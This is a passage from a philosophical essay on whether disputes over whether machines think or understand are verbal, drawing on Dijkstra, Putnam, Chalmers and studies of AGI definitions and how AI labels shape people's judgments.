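The best-known version of this view comes from a keynote address by Dijkstra (1984), *The threats to computing science*, which called Turing's question of whether machines can think "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". Dijkstra was talking to computer scientists and said only that the question was irrelevant, though people often quote him as if he had said that it has no factual answer. He thought computer scientists' real problem was to keep programs simple enough to understand, and deciding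 whether the computer thinks doesn't help with that.

The linguist Noam Chomsky made the stronger claim that asking whether a computer plays chess or translates Chinese is like asking whether aeroplanes can fly. In a passage that Quotewise reproduces, he calls these "questions of decision, not fact", because we are deciding whether to stretch a familiar word. Languages stretch words differently. Russian has a verb that covers both swimmers and ships, but Russian and English speakers don't disagree about how submarines move.

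Nintil's *All aboard the Turing Submarine* objects that swimming usually means moving parts of the body to get through water, so whether submarines swim depends on the definition. Chomsky could accept that. A more serious problem with comparing language models to submarines is that we already know how submarines move, so only the word is left to discuss, but we know much less about language models. People who disagree about whether a model understands leases often also disagree about how it will handle an unusual lease.

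Harnad (2008), in *The Annotation Game*, objects that Turing "starts on an equivocation", because we can observe what a machine does, whereas thinking is an internal state. If Harnad is right, whether a machine thinks is a question about what is happening inside it, unlike whether a submarine swims, which depends on how we use the word "swim".

### Putnam's robot

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in more detail that there may be no fact to find. In *Robots*, Putnam (1964) imagined a robot called Oscar who is *psychologically isomorphic* to us, meaning that the simplest explanations of his behaviour and of ours use the same psychological states. When Oscar sees a tomato, a switch inside him called flip-flop 72 turns on, and this plays the part that a sensation of red plays in us. He can discover that something wasn't red and say it only looked red, without knowing he contains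 any switches.

Putnam asked whether the robot Oscar is conscious, and thought the usual arguments on both sides were bad. Critics say that a robot only plays back its designers' wit, as a record plays music. Putnam replied that a robot that learns could make a joke its designers had never thought of. He added that if we discovered that we were artefacts ourselves, and that our makers had anticipated everything we say, we wouldn't conclude that we had never been conscious. But he also didn't think that the meaning of "conscious" forces anyone to apply the word to Oscar.

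Putnam took more seriously an objection that the philosopher Paul Ziff had raised in conversation. Ziff argued that only living things are conscious, and that we judge whether something is alive by its structure. If a flower in the garden turned out to contain gears and vacuum tubes, we would call it a clever mechanism, however well it grew. Putnam answered that structure matters so much with plants because they do so little. With something that acts like a person, we also consider how its behaviour is organised, and the two criteria conflict, so a robot can seem obviously a machine to one person and obviously alive to another. *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010) takes a position closer to Ziff's, arguing that only living creatures literally have psychological states.

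Putnam then imagined that robots like Oscar build robots of their own, which he called ROBOTS. The robot philosophers know all about how ROBOTS work and behave, but still wonder whether ROBOTS really have sensations. Putnam thought we would see that the robots had nothing left to discover, and that we are in the same position with Oscar. Whether Oscar is conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery", and the decision is whether to accept him as a member of our linguistic community. Until we decide, "Oscar is conscious" is neither true nor false. Putnam would have extended the word "conscious" to robots. He thought that excluding them for having hard parts was as silly as discriminating by skin colour.

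The story about ROBOTS persuades only those who already think the robots' question is empty. Someone who believes there is a fact about whether Oscar feels pain will believe the same about ROBOTS, and no decision by the robots could make a ROBOT feel pain. The philosopher Rogers Albritton, commenting on the paper, thought Putnam "too ready to give robots the vote". He accepted that in practice we might "helplessly" treat such a robot as one of us, which suggests that we wouldn't be making a decision.

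Putnam's argument also doesn't apply directly to language models, because he assumed that Oscar's psychology matched ours. A large part of the present dispute is whether a chatbot has anything like our beliefs and desires. At most, he showed that we might still have a decision to make after settling that question.

### Turing's prediction about the word

Turing expected usage to change without anyone deciding to change it. In 1950 he predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". The prediction is consistent with his refusal to settle whether machines can think by an opinion poll, because he didn't offer future usage as evidence.

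By 2000 Turing's prediction had come true only in a weak sense. People said that a slow computer was thinking, but they didn't mean much by it. When McDermott seriously claimed in 1997 that Deep Blue thought about chess, he was answering people who denied it. Usage has changed much more since then. Developers sell "reasoning models", and the language model Qwen 3 has a setting called `enable_thinking`. But anyone who says in earnest that these models think can still expect to be contradicted, for instance by Bender.

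The word "hallucinate" has changed in the way Turing expected "think" to change. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) observe in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that people now accept "language models hallucinate" without explanation. Hardly anyone believes that a chatbot sees things that aren't there when it invents a reference, but someone who says that models don't hallucinate will seem mistaken unless they explain that they are using the word differently.

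If "think" changes in the same way, everyone may agree that machines think and still argue about whether they do so in the old sense. Mays saw this in *Can Machines Think* (1952), writing that if the dispute were only about "the state of the English language in A.D. 2000", there would be no problem, and Turing's suggestion wouldn't leave people surprised and a little hurt.

### Old words and new cases

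The meaning "thinking" had before computers may not determine whether computers think. One reason comes from the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who argued in 1945 that most ordinary words have *open texture*. However carefully we define them, we may come across something the definition doesn't cover. If an animal that looked like a cat grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, we would have no rule for whether to call it a cat. Open texture differs from the ordinary vagueness of a word like "tall", which we can make precise by choosing a height, because we can't make rules for everything that might turn up.

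Dijkstra made a related complaint in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*. He said that we plan for tomorrow in yesterday's vocabulary, which doesn't quite fit because the future differs from the past.

In 1982 the American philosopher Mark Wilson told a story about islanders who have never seen an aeroplane. When one flies in and lands, they call it a great silver bird. If it had instead crashed unnoticed in the jungle and they had first found it with the crew living inside, they would have called it a house and denied that it was a bird. Either way, the islanders would believe that they were using "bird" just as they always had. Nothing in their earlier usage shows that either choice would have been a mistake.

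People first met calculating machines as office equipment. If the first computer they met had asked about their children and remembered the answers, they might have started saying, without much argument, that it thought. The old meaning of "think" may not have covered machines at all, in which case neither those who now say that machines think nor those who deny it need have changed that meaning. This makes the charge of evasive redefinition harder to prove, because the accuser has to find a standard that the critic had actually applied to machines.

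Putnam's later work suggests a limit to this argument. In 1975 he argued that a word like "gold" applies to whatever has the same underlying nature as the samples people call gold. People who mistook fool's gold for gold were therefore wrong even before anyone knew the chemistry. If "thinking" works like that, it refers to whatever process goes on in us when we think, and we could discover whether a machine has it. But we would still have to say which process we meant. When someone does a sum, their brain cells exchange chemicals and they also follow a method, and a machine might follow the same method without the chemistry.

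### Banning the word

In 2011, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a way to find out whether a dispute is verbal. The parties try to restate their disagreement without the disputed word. If they still disagree about a claim that was part of the original dispute, the dispute wasn't merely verbal. If they can't find such a claim, it probably was.

The standard example comes from William James. A squirrel clings to a tree, and as a man walks round the tree, the squirrel moves so that the trunk is always between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. If they stop using the words "go round", they can all agree that he passes to the north, east, south and west of it and never gets behind its back, which leaves them nothing to argue about.

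The National Humanities Center's *Challenges for a Humanoid Robot* (2011) points out that C-3PO, the robot from *Star Wars*, gives reports that match what he detects and generally does what he says he will do, so ignoring him would do us serious harm. Some philosophers would still hesitate to say that a robot without sensations *means* what it says. If both sides agree that C-3PO is reliable and feels nothing, they are only choosing how to use "means". The essay accepts that people are free to use the word in a way that requires feeling.

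The dispute about language models is harder to dissolve. Bender denies that chatbots understand language, while Cappelen and Dever say that they do. We have to ban "know", "believe" and "mean" as well as "understand", or the same dispute will return under another name. Bender can then say that a chatbot models which words tend to follow which, and that nobody is trying to convey anything by its text. Cappelen and Dever can say that its answers, suggestions and plans fit together as a person's do, so that we can explain them in the same way. At least four disagreements may remain:

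1. How well will the chatbot handle unfamiliar questions that depend on the same idea?
2. Does it keep track of the things its words are about, or only of the words?
3. Does it pursue the same ends when the wording, role and stakes change?
4. Does it have any experience?

Researchers can investigate a dispute about machines by asking the machine related questions. Cherkassky and Lee (2024), in *A Perspective on Large Language Models, Intelligent Machines, and Knowledge Acquisition*, blame the conflicting claims about models mainly on different notions of intelligence and knowledge. But they also ask GPT-4 several questions about each concept they test, which would be pointless if the dispute were only about words. GPT-4 said we can't be sure that a continuous function that takes the values 0 and 999 also takes the value 699. This was a real mistake, because such a function must take every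 value in between.

Cherkassky and Lee also marked GPT-4 wrong for saying that a rational number multiplied by an irrational one can give a rational number, but GPT-4 was right, since 0 × √2 = 0. GPT-4 is an old model now, so these results don't show how current ones would do, but the same kind of test would work on them.

The network that represented an Othello board provides some evidence on the second question, but it doesn't show that a chatbot keeps track of tenants and landlords in the same way. The third question is also open because the evidence that models have stable preferences is inconclusive.

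Experience is different, because Chalmers thinks some concepts are *bedrock*, meaning that we can't restate disagreements about them in simpler terms. If consciousness is one of these, two people could really disagree about it and be unable to say how without using the word, so their failure to restate the disagreement wouldn't show that it was verbal. Cappelen and Dever leave consciousness out of their argument, so they and Bender needn't disagree about it.

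Suppose they agreed on all four answers, for example that a model handles leases well and keeps track of tenants, but has no lasting aims or experience. If Bender still said that it didn't understand and Cappelen and Dever said that it did, they would be disagreeing about the word "understand". They could settle this by using two words, much as Rapaport distinguished two senses of "thinking". But it would be a mistake to do this while they still disagreed about the model.

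### Arguing about what a word should mean

People often refuse to settle for two words because they care about who gets the original one. In 2013 the philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell called this *metalinguistic negotiation*. In one of their examples, two people who know how fast the champion racehorse Secretariat ran disagree about whether he was an athlete. They disagree about whether "athlete" *should* apply to horses, because calling someone an athlete honours them. Each presses for one meaning by using the word that way, without explicitly proposing it.

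A similar dispute reached an American appeals court in 2025. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had tried to register the copyright in a picture, naming his program as the sole author. The court ruled that American copyright law requires an author to be human, partly because the law assumes that authors have lifetimes and heirs. The judges were interpreting an existing law, so they couldn't choose any meaning they liked. But they reached their decision by considering what the law uses the word "author" for, and didn't decide whether the program was creative.

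We can argue about "understands" in the same way. A critic might want to reserve the word for those we can hold responsible for what they say, because we use it to decide whose statements to rely on. A defender might want to extend it to chatbots because doing so helps people predict what chatbots will do. Neither proposal is an evasive redefinition if the person making it has a reason like these and admits that it is a proposal. The critic's proposal becomes misleading if the critic says "so it never really understood" as though someone had discovered a new fact about the machine.

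Many people connect "thinking" with moral status, so they have a practical reason to want the word defined narrowly or broadly. A company, for example, might prefer a narrow definition because it would be expensive to treat its product as something that can feel pain. But whether a machine can suffer doesn't depend on what we call it or on how much the answer would cost.

### When defenders borrow a word

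The opposite fault is to describe a limited ability with a word that implies much more. McDermott, who later defended Deep Blue, accused his own field of this in 1976. Programmers would give part of a program a name like UNDERSTAND or GOAL, then be misled by the name themselves. He called such names *wishful mnemonics*. He advised the programmer to call the part G0034 instead, then see whether he could convince himself or anyone else that G0034 implemented some part of understanding. Chalmers later gave philosophers much the same advice.

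Newell and Simon's program the General Problem Solver was another of McDermott's examples. He thought its name had caused a lot of needless excitement, and suggested calling it the Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher.

Others also complained about words borrowed from human thought. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, said of a Japanese computing project in The New York Review of Books in 1983 that, by the standards Simon and Newell had apparently held 25 years earlier, little remained to be done. But if words like "judgment" and "understanding" had their usual meanings, he thought the project's prospects were very dim. In *Machines with a Point of View*, Putnam (1982) had already noted that the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden tended to make strong claims about computers and put judicious disclaimers before or after them. Dijkstra went further in *Computing Science*, calling any description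 of machines in human terms a sign of professional immaturity.

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni use the term *strategic polysemy* for exploiting a word's several related meanings. They call it *glosslighting* when a company attracts attention with the everyday meaning of "agent" or "reasoning", then falls back on a narrow technical meaning if someone objects. It need not be deliberate, so long as the speaker could have foreseen that people would be misled.

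LaCroix and colleagues use "reasoning" as one of their main examples. A 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues at Google popularised *chain-of-thought prompting*, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Wei and colleagues left open whether the network was actually reasoning, but wrote in their title that the method "Elicits Reasoning". Later technical reports, including those for GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1, credited the method with improving "reasoning capabilities". LaCroix and colleagues say that this improvement meant better scores on standard tests.

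The title was careless, given the caveat in the paper. But to establish that "reasoning" is misleading, LaCroix and colleagues have to show that the models don't reason in the ordinary sense, and studying how people use the word can't settle whether it is accurate. Describing the method as just producing text before an answer is another case of the redescription fallacy, since a student who writes out a proof does that too.

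McDermott's advice is more useful here. We can give the intermediate text a meaningless name, G0034, and ask what it does. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut such text short or added mistakes to it, then checked whether the model's answer changed. The answer depended heavily on the text on some tasks and very little on others. That is some support for calling the text reasoning on the first kind of task, but on the second it seems more like decoration.

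Defenders can also lower the standard by describing people in thinner terms. In 2021 Bender and colleagues had called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by probability without reference to meaning. Bender quotes the reply that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted in 2022: "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". If Altman was using the phrase as she did, he was denying that people mean anything by what they say, which is very hard to believe. If he meant only that brains also make predictions, he hadn't answered her. (He may just have been joking.)

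### What companies mean by AGI

Definitions of AI have a similar weakness. Bender asks whether a system counts as AI if it can do *something* that only people could do before, or only if it can do *anything* people can do. "Artificial general intelligence" was supposed to mean roughly the second, but companies have defined it in very different ways.

OpenAI's 2018 definition requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work. The company hadn't released a language model at the time, so it can't have lowered the standard to fit one. It also had a reason to choose a definition about work, since its charter is about who benefits from the technology. We can roughly check whether a machine meets the definition by seeing which jobs it can take over. OpenAI doesn't offer the definition as a standard for *thinking*, and it would be a poor one, since no individual person could meet it.

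The definition therefore does fairly well on the questions we asked about critics' standards. The mistake is to change definitions halfway through an argument. Someone who cites Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 as proof that OpenAI has built AGI is ignoring the company's own definition, because the test measures skill at puzzle games and the definition requires the ability to do most of the world's work.

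In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. A "Competent AGI" would do at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they said nobody had built one. But they classed ChatGPT as an "Emerging AGI", which only has to match an unskilled person or do somewhat better. Levels are more informative than a yes or no, and the researchers published theirs in full. Still, "Emerging AGI" gives a 2023 chatbot some of the prestige of a term that most people associate with something much more capable. A plainer label such as "level 1" would have conveyed the same information.

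In March 2024, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI might arrive within five years if it meant passing human tests, but could take longer on other definitions. Someone who predicts AGI in five years on the first definition and someone who predicts it in thirty years on a stricter one may not disagree.

### The same words under a different label

Psychologists can test how much people's judgments depend on the word "AI" by giving them identical material under different labels. In 2024 Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak asked people to describe a difficult situation they faced, then sent each of them a reply written by either a person or Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The researchers separately varied whether they told the recipient that the reply came from a person or from AI. The chatbot's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but people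 felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI.

This could be prejudice, but it could also follow from what "heard" means. If you believe that a chatbot can't hear anyone, you have a reason to feel less heard when you learn that one wrote the reply. A birthday card also means less if you discover that a shop sent it automatically, even though the words are the same. If the meaning of "heard" explains the result, the label should matter most for qualities that depend on the author, such as care, and much less for qualities of the text itself.

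A larger project by Matan Rubin and colleagues, published in 2025, found a similar effect. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, people rated AI-written replies as more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about that person. People also found a reply less empathic when they suspected that its supposedly human author had used AI.

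Prejudice better explains some results about art. In 2023 Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues showed people AI-made paintings, some of them labelled as human work. People rated the paintings labelled as human work as more profound and worth more, which might reflect beliefs about the artist. But they also rated them as more *beautiful*, though a label doesn't change how a painting looks. People may admire a painting more when they think someone worked hard on it, so this isn't conclusive evidence of prejudice.

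But an AI label doesn't always lower people's opinions. In experiments that Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore published in 2019, people made numerical estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and could revise them after seeing advice. They relied more on the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. A general prejudice against machines would have had the opposite effect, so people seem to distinguish between what they expect machines to do well and what they want from another person.
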